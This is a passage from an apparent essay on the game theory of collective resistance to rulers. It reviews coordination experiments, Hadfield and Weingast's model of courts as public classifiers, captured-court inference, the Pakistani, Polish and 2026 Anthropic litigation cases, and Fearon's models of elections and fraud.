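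Leaders can also identify likely resisters before anyone resists. In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui (2007) found that communication in the one-shot game raised the share of rounds without a transgression from 7 percent to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether the responders communicated before or after the leader chose. When leaders could read the messages, responders wrote different ones, and leaders used them to choose whom to rob. Communication can therefore help people resist, but it can also help a leader who reads it to divide them. This matters if an AI company carries the messages.

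In the later study, Cason and Mui infer that leaders have an incentive to make their subordinates' communication observable. Their example is China's requirement that microblog users register under their real names. They also argue that even apolitical clubs and cafés can threaten such leaders, because regular contact helps people learn who would stand by them.

Each group in Weingast's model represents many people, and people deciding together might be more calculating than a single student. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, therefore replaced each individual player with a group. Resistance and divide and conquer were as common as among individuals, and communication again helped to deter leaders from transgressing.

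### Focal points when payoffs are unequal

People who have decided to resist may still disagree about what to demand. A union might want to restore the right to strike while a business association wants its confiscated property back, even though both prefer any joint campaign to none. Schelling's respondents often accepted an obvious choice that favoured the other player, which suggests that a prominent demand could settle such disputes.

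Later experiments found much less willingness to do so. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of players choose X or Y without communicating, and paid them only if they matched. When each player got 5 for matching on either letter, the choices implied a match in 64 percent of random pairings. When matching on X paid one player 5 and the other 5.10, and matching on Y reversed these amounts, the rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from tossing coins. It was 46 percent when the larger payoff was 6 and 47 percent when it was 10.

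The effect was larger in a game with three slices of a pie, one of which differed in colour and position. With equal payoffs, 94 percent of players chose the distinctive slice and the matching rate was 89 percent. In two versions with unequal payoffs, the matching rates were 31 and 25 percent.

Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated these games with 142 students in Germany to find out what players were thinking. Each student wrote a message to persuade a teammate of a choice. In the X-Y game, the matching rate fell from 93 percent with equal payoffs to 49 percent with the smallest difference. Research assistants classified the messages. Among those that reasoned about the other side's behaviour, 48 of 56 started from the prominence of X when payoffs were equal, but only 9 of 92 did so when they differed slightly. Most of the others assumed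 that people would go for their own larger payoff. Players fail to match if both insist on their favourite or both give way.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes improved coordination on the prominent option only when payoffs were equal.

Making the focal point more obvious helped somewhat. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) used pies with one red slice and one to ten white ones. In four games where players had opposing preferences, 53 to 55 percent chose the red slice when the pie had two slices, and 72 to 77 percent did when it had eleven. Matching rates rose from about 50 percent to between 57 and 61 percent. Adding white slices did not reliably help in games where the options also differed in fairness or total value.

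In a second experiment, Rojo Arjona and colleagues gave each participant all four kinds of pie. Between 66 and 87 percent chose red in the games with opposing preferences, even though some of the pies had only two slices. The researchers suspect that people who had recognised the red slice as a useful guide in the larger pies kept using it in the smaller ones. If institutions work similarly, a court that people rely on in ordinary disputes would be a stronger focal point in a crisis than one they rarely use.

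A focal point can also fail because other options are prominent, even when everyone's payoffs are equal. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, asked students to match on one of three names. When the options were the little-known presidents James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 percent chose Tianjin, the only city. When Abraham Lincoln and George Washington replaced the obscure presidents, only 22 percent chose Tianjin. Yet 80 percent picked it from the second list when asked to find the odd one out, so the students could see that it was different but did not use the difference to coordinate. A court ruling might similarly fail as a focal point if a famous politician were also calling for a march and a union for a strike.

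Everyone in these matching games gains from agreement, but the beneficiary in Weingast's game may gain if resistance fails. The results therefore apply most directly to disputes among people who already want to resist. They make it doubtful that groups with different interests will agree on one interpretation of a constitution just because it is prominent.

### The threat of overthrow

Weingast's self-enforcing limits work only if the ruler foresees resistance. Almost a fifth of written constitutions include an explicit right to resist the government, and one rationale for such rights is that they discipline elites by reminding people of their collective power. *Do Rights to Resistance Discipline the Elites?* (Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen, 2020) tested whether a threat of overthrow disciplines elites.

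They put 378 participants into groups of six and ranked the members of each group by lottery. In each of 50 rounds, the players met in random pairs, and each either claimed a prize or conceded it. If one claimed and the other conceded, the claimer got 10 and the other got 1. If both claimed or both conceded, neither got anything. Players saw an on-screen recommendation that the higher-ranked player claim and the lower-ranked player concede, but nobody enforced it.

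In some versions, a player who won 10 could give part of it to the other player. In some, the group could also overthrow the ranking if all three pairs failed to coordinate in the same round, and a new lottery then reassigned the ranks. The three lowest-ranked players could expect to gain from this, so the three highest had reason to share more to keep them content.

The threat of overthrow did not lead high-ranked players to transfer more. Transfers averaged 1.99 without the threat and 2.06 with it, a difference well within chance. Of the 15 groups that could both make transfers and overthrow the ranking, 14 had at least one overthrow. These groups earned 61 percent of the maximum possible, compared with 67 percent for groups that could make transfers but not overthrow the ranking.

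Six of the 15 groups nevertheless had no overthrows in the second half of the experiment. Their high-ranked players gave away 2.5 on average, compared with 1.4 in the other groups, and still earned more (5.01 per round rather than 3.31). These players had already been more generous before they reached the top, so they had not learned generosity from seeing their predecessors overthrown. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues conclude that overthrow worked by selection, reshuffling the ranks until generous people happened to be in charge.

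They describe the other elites as myopic, but free riding among the elite could also explain the result. Players did not know whom they were paired with, so a generous player could not earn personal goodwill, while all the high-ranked players would benefit from any stability the gift produced. A single ruler doesn't have this problem, and the leaders in Cason and Mui's experiments did respond to resistance, since they stopped robbing both responders after early defeats. The overthrow experiment is therefore better evidence about a divided elite than about a dominant actor under unified control.

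### Courts, crowds and violence

None of these experiments included a court that ruled on a leader's conduct or a written list of forbidden acts. The ranking in the overthrow experiment was a public, unenforced rule, but it protected the privileged. When players could neither share their winnings nor overthrow the ranking, groups earned 47 percent of what full compliance would have produced, no better than if everyone had tossed a coin. The option of sharing raised this to 67 percent, so people seem to follow an unequal rule more readily when they get something in return.

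A recommendation from a third party is somewhat closer to a ruling. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated-equilibrium recommendations*, tested such recommendations in six games where the players preferred different outcomes. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues report that when the payoffs were very unequal, even an explicit recommendation failed, because the players it disadvantaged resisted it. In McAdams and Nadler's earlier work, a spinner with no authority shifted people's choices. A public recommendation can therefore have an effect, but apparently a limited one when it puts one side at too great a disadvantage.

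A more direct test would add a public ruling to Weingast's game. After the leader robbed one responder, a neutral party would announce that the act broke a rule both responders had accepted at the start. Researchers could compare this with a version where each responder received the ruling privately. Since the players would already know about the robbery, any difference would have to come from changed expectations or a sense of obligation.

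When there are only two responders, neither can leave resistance to the other, whereas in a country of millions most people could stay home without changing the outcome. Two people can also settle their plans with one private message each, which millions cannot do. Experiments with two responders may therefore understate both the temptation to free-ride and the usefulness of a public institution.

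The risks were also mild. A victim lost only 1 point if a challenge failed, and the worst retaliation was being made the next victim, whereas a real protester might be shot. The leaders in these experiments also could not block a message or change its wording before it reached the other responder.

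## How courts and statutes mark a transgression, even when weakened

The students in the experiment could see exactly how much the leader had taken and from whom. Outside the laboratory, people often disagree about whether a powerful actor has done wrong. When a government closes a newspaper over unpaid taxes, some people see an attack on the press and others see ordinary tax collection, and nobody knows how many hold each view. People who would defend the same limits may still fail to act together because they disagree about whether the closure broke one.

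### Law as a shared classification

Weingast took up this problem with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Their paper *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast 2012) models a society that enforces its rules without police or bailiffs. As they explain in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, the model has one seller and two buyers who can deal repeatedly. The seller can profit from acts that harm a buyer, and the buyer's only punishment is to refuse to deal with the seller in the next period. Only a boycott by both buyers is enough to deter the seller. Hadfield and Weingast note that the buyers could equally be citizens and the seller a sovereign.

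Both buyers see everything the seller does, but each has private views about which acts count as a breach. If the seller delivers late after a flood, one buyer may consider this a breach without knowing whether the other does. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a *classification institution*, which publicly sorts acts into breaches and non-breaches. A court can fill this role, as could the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. Although the institution punishes nobody, its rulings let each buyer know how the other will classify the late delivery, provided both know they consult the same institution.

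A buyer loses something by boycotting, so she will join a boycott on the other's behalf only if the scheme also deters enough of the acts she cares about herself. If it ignored her interests, she would stay out and the boycott would fail. The official classification will rarely match anyone's private views exactly, but each buyer must prefer it to no deterrence. Hadfield and Weingast contrast this requirement with earlier accounts of law as a focal point, including McAdams's from 2000, which treat the problem as one of pure coordination.

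Hadfield and Weingast use this model to derive the attributes that a classification institution needs. Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller had proposed similar lists, but Hadfield and Weingast derive theirs by asking what a buyer would have to know before accepting the losses from a boycott.

| Attribute | What it requires | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The scheme protects everyone whose help punishment requires | A neglected group stays out, and the boycott is too small |
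| Publicity | Everyone can consult the rulings and the materials behind them | People cannot tell what the ruling is or whether others know it |
| Clarity and uniqueness | Each act has one classification, and a recognised authority settles doubts | People consult the same law and reach different answers |
| Stability | Classifications last | A costly boycott today buys little protection later |
| Prospectivity and congruence | Rules precede the acts they cover, and later rulings follow from them | The seller does not know what to avoid, and buyers cannot predict rulings |
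| Generality | People can reason from existing rules to new cases | Nobody knows how the scheme treats an unfamiliar harm |
| Impersonal, neutral and independent reasoning | The result does not depend on who decides or on outside interests | People have to guess the judge's loyalties as well as the law |
| Public reasoning and open process | Those affected can present evidence and hear the reasons | Rulings miss harms that only the victim knows about, and teach people little about the next case |

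In Hadfield and Weingast's account, universality means only that the scheme must protect the people who are essential to enforcement, so the scheme can be stable while neglecting everyone else.

Clarity matters so much because each group's decision to resist depends on how the others read a ruling. In the earlier example of ten groups, suppose a court issues an ambiguous ruling. Each group independently has the same chance of reading it as a condemnation, and resists only if it does. If that chance is 80 percent, a group that sees a condemnation gains about 1.6 on average by resisting. If it is 70 percent, the group loses about 0.4. An average of seven groups would still see a condemnation, which is just enough to win, but none would resist because of the risk of falling short. Hadfield and Weingast argue more generally that a legal order can tolerate much less uncertainty than any one person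 could, because people must also predict one another's readings.

### How the same power can serve a ruler

McAdams's theory begins with smaller disputes. Suppose two neighbours claim the same strip of land, and each wants it but would rather give way than fight. If a public ruling awards the land to one of them, the other expects the winner to stand firm and so gives way, even if nobody enforces the ruling.

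This mechanism does not inherently favour limits on power. A decree that names an enemy of the state can lead each person to expect that everyone else will shun the target and that anyone who stays friendly will be alone. Hadfield and Weingast raise this objection to earlier focal-point models, including McAdams's, which they say are also compatible with a consistent dictatorship. They answer that a system that relies on voluntary punishment must protect the people who carry it out. A ruler with a police force can partly escape this requirement by punishing those who refuse to join in. The attributes in the table therefore help explain when people will voluntarily defend a limit, but a ruler can also use public, clear and stable laws to organise obedience.

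### From suspicion to action

Suppose a government secretly takes money from a public pension fund to reward its supporters. A union has noticed late payments, an auditor has seen an odd transfer, and a newspaper has printed a rumour. Each suspects wrongdoing, but none knows how strongly the others suspect it.

A pensioner sues. The court hears from all of them and lets the government reply, which brings the scattered evidence together. It then rules that the transfers broke the law. The ruling makes the union more confident that the government took the money. Because the finding is common knowledge, the union also has more reason to expect the churches and business associations to act. A group that benefited from the transfers can no longer pretend it never knew about them.

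People still need to know what to demand and when to act. The court can help by ordering the government to return the pension money by 1 June. On 2 June everyone can check whether it has, without understanding the accounting. The order turns an arguable transgression into an obvious one, which may be especially useful when the court cannot enforce its orders.

If the government expects a general strike on 2 June, it may return the money in May. An observer would then see the government obey a court order, just as if the court had enforced it. The coordinating effect is therefore hardest to detect when the expectation of a strike is enough to make the government comply.

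### What a statute settles beforehand

If a statute already forbids the government from spending pension money on anything but pensions, people have less to argue about once such spending is discovered. The government also knows in advance that the spending is likely to provoke resistance, and it cannot be deterred without knowing this. A court that invented the rule afterwards could organise punishment, but too late to prevent the act.

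Before groups A and B know which of them will lose money, both have reason to support a rule that protects each of them. Once the government has robbed A and paid B, B has reason to favour a looser rule. A statute passed beforehand records the rule B accepted when it did not know which side it would be on.

A statute can also remain useful after the dominant actor has captured the courts, because people can compare the actor's conduct with the text themselves. This works best for procedural rules like those Young recommends, such as a duty to publish accounts every quarter or hold an election by a fixed date. The dominant actor could repeal the statute, but the repeal would be a public event.

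A careful actor can do a lot of damage without crossing a fixed legal line. Hadfield and Weingast stress that no legislature can foresee every harm, so the institution they describe must be able to classify new cases. When the courts are captured, people lose much of this ability to extend old rules to new conduct, and the statute protects them mainly against the abuses its drafters anticipated.

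### What a captured court can still signal

A captured court usually sides with the dominant actor, so its occasional rulings against that actor are surprising. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose people think a disputed act is equally likely to be a breach or innocent. An independent court condemns 80 percent of breaches and 10 percent of innocent acts. A captured court condemns only 20 percent of breaches and 1 percent of innocent acts. In the table, silence includes dismissing a case or never hearing it.

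| | Independent court | Captured court |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns a real breach | 80% | 20% |
| Condemns an innocent act | 10% | 1% |
| Belief in a breach after condemnation | 89% | 95% |
| Belief in a breach after silence | 18% | 45% |

These beliefs follow from how each court would rule on 100 breaches and 100 innocent acts. The independent court would condemn 80 of the breaches and 10 of the innocent acts, so 80 of its 90 condemnations, or 89 percent, would be correct. The captured court would condemn 20 breaches and one innocent act, so 20 of its 21 condemnations, or 95 percent, would be correct. It would be silent about the other 80 breaches and 99 innocent acts, so its silence would lower people's belief in a breach only from 50 to 45 percent.

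The captured court's condemnation is more convincing only because capture reduced mistaken condemnations to a tenth of their former rate but correct ones only to a quarter. If the captured court condemned 5 percent of innocent acts instead of 1 percent, its condemnation would raise belief that a transgression occurred only to 80 percent. At 2.5 percent, the two courts would be equally convincing.

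People also need to know whether their court is independent or captured. Someone who mistakes a captured court for an independent one will take its silence as good evidence of innocence and lower their estimate of the chance of a transgression to 18 percent. A dominant actor therefore gains from preserving a captured court's reputation by keeping its robes and procedures and letting it occasionally rule against the government on small matters.

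A captured court deters the sovereign less because it rarely condemns robberies, even when everyone understands its bias. In Weingast's game, the sovereign gets 6 by behaving well, 8 by robbing one group without resistance, and 0 if both groups resist. Suppose the groups resist whenever the court condemns a robbery and never otherwise. With the independent court, robbing one group gives the sovereign an average of 1.6, so it behaves well. With the captured court, the average is 6.4, so it robs. If the court never condemns by mistake, it must condemn more than a quarter of robberies to deter the sovereign. This captured court condemns too few, even though people find each of its condemnations more convincing than one from the independent court.

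The reality could be worse, because a dominant actor would put the most pressure on the court in the cases it cared about most, so the 20 percent might consist almost entirely of minor breaches. On the other hand, when a loyal judge rules against the dominant actor, people may suspect that insiders expect the actor to fall, which could encourage resistance regardless of the facts of the case.

The inference reverses when the captured court judges the dominant actor's rivals. Suppose it condemns 99 percent of the breaches that rivals commit and 80 percent of their innocent acts. For someone who initially thinks a breach is 50 percent likely, a condemnation raises that belief only to 55 percent, whereas an acquittal lowers it to 5 percent. People who understand the bias should therefore largely ignore a guilty verdict against an opposition leader. People who do not understand it may abandon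 the leader, and the dominant actor's supporters can use the verdict as a signal to act together whether or not they believe it.

### Pakistan and Poland

In March 2007 General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president and army chief, suspended the chief justice, Iftikhar Chaudhry, after Chaudhry refused to resign. Chaudhry's court had blocked the sale of the state steel mill and demanded answers about missing people allegedly held by the intelligence agencies. Lawyers boycotted the courts and marched in protest. When Chaudhry drove from Islamabad to Lahore to address the bar there, crowds along the road slowed him so much that a trip of a few hours took about a day. Television showed viewers how many others had turned out. In July the Supreme Court reinstated Chaudhry, and Musharraf accepted the ruling.

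On 3 November, while the court was considering whether he could lawfully remain president, Musharraf declared an emergency and suspended the constitution. The same day, Chaudhry and six colleagues issued an order against the emergency, telling officials not to enforce it. The order was clear and public, but the army stood by Musharraf. The authorities detained Chaudhry and other judges and took private news channels off the air. Musharraf installed a new chief justice, whose court upheld the emergency.

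The November order failed as an immediate call to resist, but it left the lawyers with a simple demand to restore the judges Musharraf had removed. His allies lost the elections of February 2008, and he resigned that August under threat of impeachment. His successor, Asif Ali Zardari, delayed Chaudhry's return, so the lawyers kept pressing their demand. In February 2009 the Supreme Court, still under the chief justice Musharraf had installed, barred Zardari's rival Nawaz Sharif from elected office. Sharif's supporters treated the ruling as a political attack and joined the lawyers' march on the capital the next month. The government announced Chaudhry's reinstatement before the marchers arrived.

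These events fit the idea that people discount a compromised court's verdict against a rival, and that a dispute over judges can give different groups a common demand. They are weaker evidence that judgments alone led people to act. The lawyers could already organise through bar associations, and their boycott gave them some leverage of their own. Sharif also had personal reasons to march, and the army reportedly pressed Zardari's government to settle.

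In a later case, in Poland, the court lost. In March 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal struck down a law that the governing Law and Justice party had passed to change how the Tribunal worked. The government refused to publish the judgment in the official journal. Activists projected its text onto the prime minister's office, large crowds marched in Warsaw, and Supreme Court judges and several city councils declared that they would respect the Tribunal's rulings anyway. The government did not give in. It gained control of the Tribunal by the end of the year and won re-election in 2019. Many of its voters did not regard the dispute as a breach they had to punish. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the Tribunal's classification of the government's conduct was too far from their own. A lack of common knowledge does not convincingly explain the failure, because the ruling was public and other institutions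 had committed themselves to it.

### Contradictory rulings on Anthropic

Pakistanis could discount the court that upheld the emergency, because Musharraf had removed the judges who opposed it. Conflicting rulings are harder to resolve when each court has a reasonable claim to independence, as happened in a 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. The government is the more powerful party and Anthropic is its target, so the case is useful for studying conflicting signals rather than corporate capture.

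The US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, President Trump responded on 27 February by directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

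The president's announcement was itself a powerful public signal. According to the order, agencies began cutting off Claude the same day, and one State Department message gave "per POTUS" as the reason. More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic to express what the company described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about associating with it. This reaction was not pure coordination, since contractors had reason to fear punishment as well as isolation, but it shows how quickly a ruler's announcement can affect people outside his chain of command.

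Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. The California court blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. The next day, *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by D.C. Circuit* (Reddy, Talati and Andrews, 2026) pointed to the tension between the two rulings.

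The final rulings differed more. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution.

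The two rulings can be partly reconciled, because they applied different statutes and only the California case covered the president's directive and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The California court also accepted that the department was free to choose another AI supplier. But the courts disagreed about more than statutory wording. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the judge, Rita Lin, concluded that its remaining complaint about trust rested on the company's speech. At the Washington hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that unpredictable AI and a lack of trust in the supplier could justify the designation.

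The illustrative figures from the captured-court example show how such a split can leave people who hear the same two rulings with different beliefs. Suppose one court condemns an act, another clears it, and their errors are independent. Someone who regards both courts as independent ends up 64 percent confident that a breach occurred, compared with 89 percent after the condemnation alone. Someone who thinks the second court is captured discounts its ruling and ends up at 87 percent. A third person, who thinks the first court is as biased against the government as the captured court was against the dominant actor's rivals, ends up at 22 percent.

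These figures do not estimate the bias of any judge in the Anthropic litigation, but people who want to dismiss either ruling can easily point to who appointed the judges. Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority, and Joe Biden appointed Lin. If groups choose which court to believe along party lines, each ruling may coordinate people within a camp but make a coalition across camps less likely. The groups would then lack the single classification that Hadfield and Weingast's model requires.

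In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticised the August decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute. The institute argued that the military must be able to rely on its AI suppliers, but Thayer accepted Lin's view that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. People who disagree about whether this act was a breach may still agree on who should decide, and they might object together if the government openly defied a final judgment.

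The lawsuits also gave outsiders an occasion to take a public position. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs for Anthropic from 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, former military service secretaries, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, so its employees worked for a company that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. In Cason and Mui's experiments, resistance seldom succeeded unless the beneficiary signalled support for the victim. Here, people on the beneficiary's side did so, though the companies themselves did not sign the briefs. Many of the briefs were filed before either court had ruled, so the prospect of a hearing prompted them rather than a judgment.

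The judgments' effect on behaviour is harder to establish. The California court noted in August that the government had complied with its March order for more than five months. But the order was enforceable and the government usually expects to obey courts, so its compliance is little evidence of what a court without enforcement power could achieve. The trade group CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. The theory would predict this, but CCIA had backed Anthropic in court and is not a neutral observer.

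Hadfield and Weingast's remedy for contradictory classifications is a recognised authority that everyone expects to settle them. The US appeals system provides one, but it is slow. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition cited the conflict with the California ruling as one reason. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the government's appeal against the California court's March order had been waiting in another appeals court for the Washington decision.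 More than seven months after the two courts first diverged, contractors still had no final answer about which court other contractors would follow.

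## Elections as scheduled public tests

An election falls on a date that people can know years ahead, whereas a court rules only when someone brings a case, and nobody knows in advance when the final judgment will come. If the dominant actor cancels the election, everyone can see the breach without reading a judgment. If the vote goes ahead, millions of people who had no way to compare their experiences learn on the same night how many others are unhappy.

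In the coordination theory, a ruler who loses an election leaves because she expects a revolt if she stays. Fearon built his model to explain why people who can credibly threaten a revolt over an election would use elections at all, when they could also threaten one over theft or bad policy. Przeworski argues that parties accept defeat because they expect to compete again, but this does not explain the use of elections, since a coin toss would rotate power between the parties just as well. Fearon answers that the threat of revolt works badly when each citizen knows only how the ruler has treated him.

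### Dividing a fixed sum

In the model, a ruler has a fixed sum to spend each year. She decides how much to give each of n citizens and keeps the rest. Any citizen can protest at a cost to himself. If at least k citizens protest, the ruler loses office and gets nothing from then on.

Suppose a ruler divides 100 each year between herself and nine citizens, and five protesters are enough to remove her. Everyone values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. If every citizen can see what the others receive, together they can hold her to paying each of them 10. She keeps 10 a year, which is worth 100 to her today if it continues indefinitely, so she gains nothing by taking the whole 100 once and losing office. The citizens' threat to protest is credible because each expects to get nothing in future if they let a breach pass. Protesting protects an income worth 90 today to each citizen, who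 will therefore protest at any cost up to that amount. This is Weingast's game with more players, and it has the same bad equilibrium, in which nobody protests and the ruler keeps everything.

Now suppose each citizen sees only his own share. The ruler can cut off one citizen and keep the extra 10, while the other eight receive their usual payment and suspect nothing. The victim could protest, and if the others joined whenever they saw anyone protesting, the ruler would still have reason to pay everyone. Fearon shows that this arrangement can support the same payments as before. However, it works only if everyone learns of one person's protest, and in a large country the police can remove a lone protester before anyone notices.

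The arrangement fails if outsiders can see a protest only when at least two people take part. The ruler then gains by taking the share of any one of the nine citizens, because a lone protest would go unseen and do her no harm. Fearon proves that in every equilibrium without recurring protests, the citizens get nothing and the ruler keeps the full 100, even though five protesters could still remove her.

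An election fixes this problem. After making her payments, the ruler can let the citizens vote on whether she stays, and then decide whether to accept the result. The citizens protest if she holds no election or if she loses and stays in office, and all nine can see either breach. If she needs every vote to stay, and each citizen votes against her when he gets less than 10, she loses the election by cutting off even one citizen. The payments therefore return to 10 each, and a citizen who is cut off can make his complaint public by voting instead of risking a lone protest.

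Under majority rule the ruler needs only five of the nine votes. Fearon describes an equilibrium in which she picks five citizens at random each year and gives them 18 each, so that everyone still averages 10 a year. But if the same five citizens were always the cheapest to satisfy, she would pay only them, and the other four would get nothing every year. A ruler can therefore still divide and conquer under elections, with the support of a majority.

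Elections can also let citizens remove a ruler without a revolt. In another version of the model, a single citizen cannot tell theft by the ruler from bad luck. Suppose an honest ruler's policies fail through bad luck one year in ten. Without elections, the citizen has to revolt in every bad year, because otherwise the ruler could steal and blame bad luck. He therefore has to fight an honest ruler one year in ten. With an election, he announces that the ruler must go, and she leaves because she expects a revolt if she refuses. She loses office just as often, but the citizen no longer has to fight to remove her.

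### The date and the result

An election's scheduled date helps people coordinate resistance to a ruler who cancels or postpones the vote. The result helps them coordinate against a ruler who loses but stays in office, and it also pools what individuals know about how the ruler has treated them. A ruler can hold elections on schedule for decades while making the results worthless, so that people who are ready to punish a cancelled vote or a refusal to leave office never see either.

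Fearon considered subtle fraud the likely weak point of self-enforcing democracy. If citizens have different impressions of whether the totals are genuine, they are in the same position as the nine who saw only their own shares. The ruler can also undermine democracy gradually by prosecuting one opponent, buying a television station, filling the electoral commission with supporters and padding the vote in a few districts. Each step may be too small to serve as a signal for revolt. In 2006, Fearon gave Vladimir Putin's Russia as an example.

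In the 2011 version of the paper, Fearon added the danger that a losing faction controls the army and prefers to fight. A party system can reduce this danger if today's losers may win later, though it somewhat weakens voters' control over politicians. He also showed that organisations able to observe and announce the extent of popular discontent can make a ruler prefer fair elections to facing periodic revolts.

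### Why a doubtful result may fail

In Fearon's model, citizens vote on how the ruler has treated them. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) gives the election an even smaller role. In its model, the result is only a public signal of the incumbent's popularity, and no payoff depends on who formally won. Each citizen uses the result and his own opinion of the incumbent to estimate how many others would protest if she stayed. The estimate matters to him because larger protests are safer to join. The incumbent weighs staying and facing the protest she expects against what she would get by leaving.

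After a terrible result for the incumbent, citizens expect a large protest regardless of the law, while after a triumph they expect almost none. For results in between, either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so the legal rule can matter. If people expect a large protest when an incumbent stays in office with less than 50 percent of the vote, and a small one otherwise, they will be right. An incumbent with 49 percent then leaves at once. A threshold of 47 percent could work equally well if it fell within this middle range, but half the vote is a natural focal point.

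A legal threshold outside the middle range is not enforced. In the first round of Algeria's 1991 parliamentary election, the Islamic Salvation Front won more than twice as many votes as any other party, and the army cancelled the second round. Little and colleagues interpret this as a case in which the government had lost under the official rules but still had enough support to stay in power.

The middle range tends to exist when people's decisions depend heavily on what they expect others to do. Little and colleagues find that this is more likely when results are informative and citizens are not too polarised. People who love or hate the incumbent act on their own feelings, and people who distrust the count learn little from it about their neighbours. The incumbent may still leave after a bad enough result, but how bad it must be depends on how difficult or risky protest is, and need not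 match the threshold set by law. However, more than one equilibrium is sometimes possible even when an election is uninformative.

Uncertainty about fraud damages the signal from an election more than fraud of a known size. If everyone believes that the incumbent has added 5 points, they can subtract 5. Suppose instead that people have no evidence except the announced figure, which they think differs from the true one by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the incumbent announces 56 percent, the chance that her true share was below half is about 2 percent. If she announces 51 percent, it is about 37 percent. People then have reason to suspect theft but can't be confident that others will treat the result as a defeat. When everyone trusts the count, even a close result such as 49.9 percent is clearly below half.

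Reports from observers, journalists or parallel vote counts can reduce the error. In the model, reports of more fraud lead to larger protests, and precise enough reports can make an unenforceable electoral rule enforceable.

### Evidence from disputed elections

Crowds brought down governments after disputed elections in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. Joshua Tucker, who co-wrote the model, had earlier argued that fraud helped people overcome their collective action problem in these "colour revolutions". As Little and colleagues summarise the argument, a stolen election can be a powerful focal point for people living under an abusive government. A driver who refuses to pay a bribe faces the policeman alone, whereas a stolen national election wrongs millions of people on the same day. They also have a clear demand and a deadline, because they need to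 act before the supposed winner takes office.

Tucker did not claim that fraud eliminates free riding. Once 100,000 people are in the street, the next person may still prefer to stay warm at home. The security forces in all four countries also refrained from armed attacks on the crowds. These cases became famous because the protests succeeded, so they show how fraud can help people coordinate but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

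Opposition parties have an incentive to allege fraud whenever they lose, which makes their complaints hard to interpret. Hyde and Marinov (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argue that this discourages clean elections in new democracies, because an honest government faces the same accusations as a dishonest one. Reputable international observers can help citizens act together against real fraud and discredit "sore loser" protests when the vote was fair. Hyde and Marinov examined this argument using patterns of protest after elections. Little and colleagues cite their work as consistent with the prediction that people protest more after reports of fraud. It is hard to establish that the reports cause the protests, because observers may be most critical where fraud is blatant and people would have protested anyway.

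There is better evidence that observers affect the vote itself. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, observers visited polling stations in a nearly random pattern. According to Fearon, Susan Hyde found that the incumbent, Robert Kocharian, received almost 6 percent less on average at monitored stations in the first round. This suggests that observers deterred some fraud, but it does not test whether their public statements helped anyone coordinate. Fearon also notes that the growing number of monitoring groups often produces confused signals, a problem similar to the contradictory court rulings on Anthropic.

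Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2017), in *Transparency, Protest and Democratic Stability*, studied public information more broadly, measuring transparency by how much economic data governments report to the World Bank. They argue that well-informed voters are better at voting out bad leaders, so they have less reason to protest after an election. In their model, a narrow victory can itself provoke protest if published figures pointed to a comfortable one, because it reveals that many people's private experience of the government was bad.

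Their data covered 88 periods of democratic rule, 19 of which ended in collapse. When economic growth was average, a rise of one standard deviation in transparency was associated with a 45 to 85 percent lower risk of collapse. In their earlier work on autocracies, the same rise was associated with a 40 to 50 percent higher risk that a revolt or a transition to democracy would end the regime, although that estimate was imprecise. More transparent autocracies also had more strikes and demonstrations, but not more coups.

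This contrast fits the view that public information helps people coordinate and that elections let them remove a leader without a revolt. But 19 collapses is a small sample, and a state competent enough to publish good statistics may survive for other reasons. Hollyer and colleagues controlled for income per head and past collapses, but acknowledge that some bias probably remains. Their measure also concerns economic statistics, so it only indirectly supports claims about vote counts.

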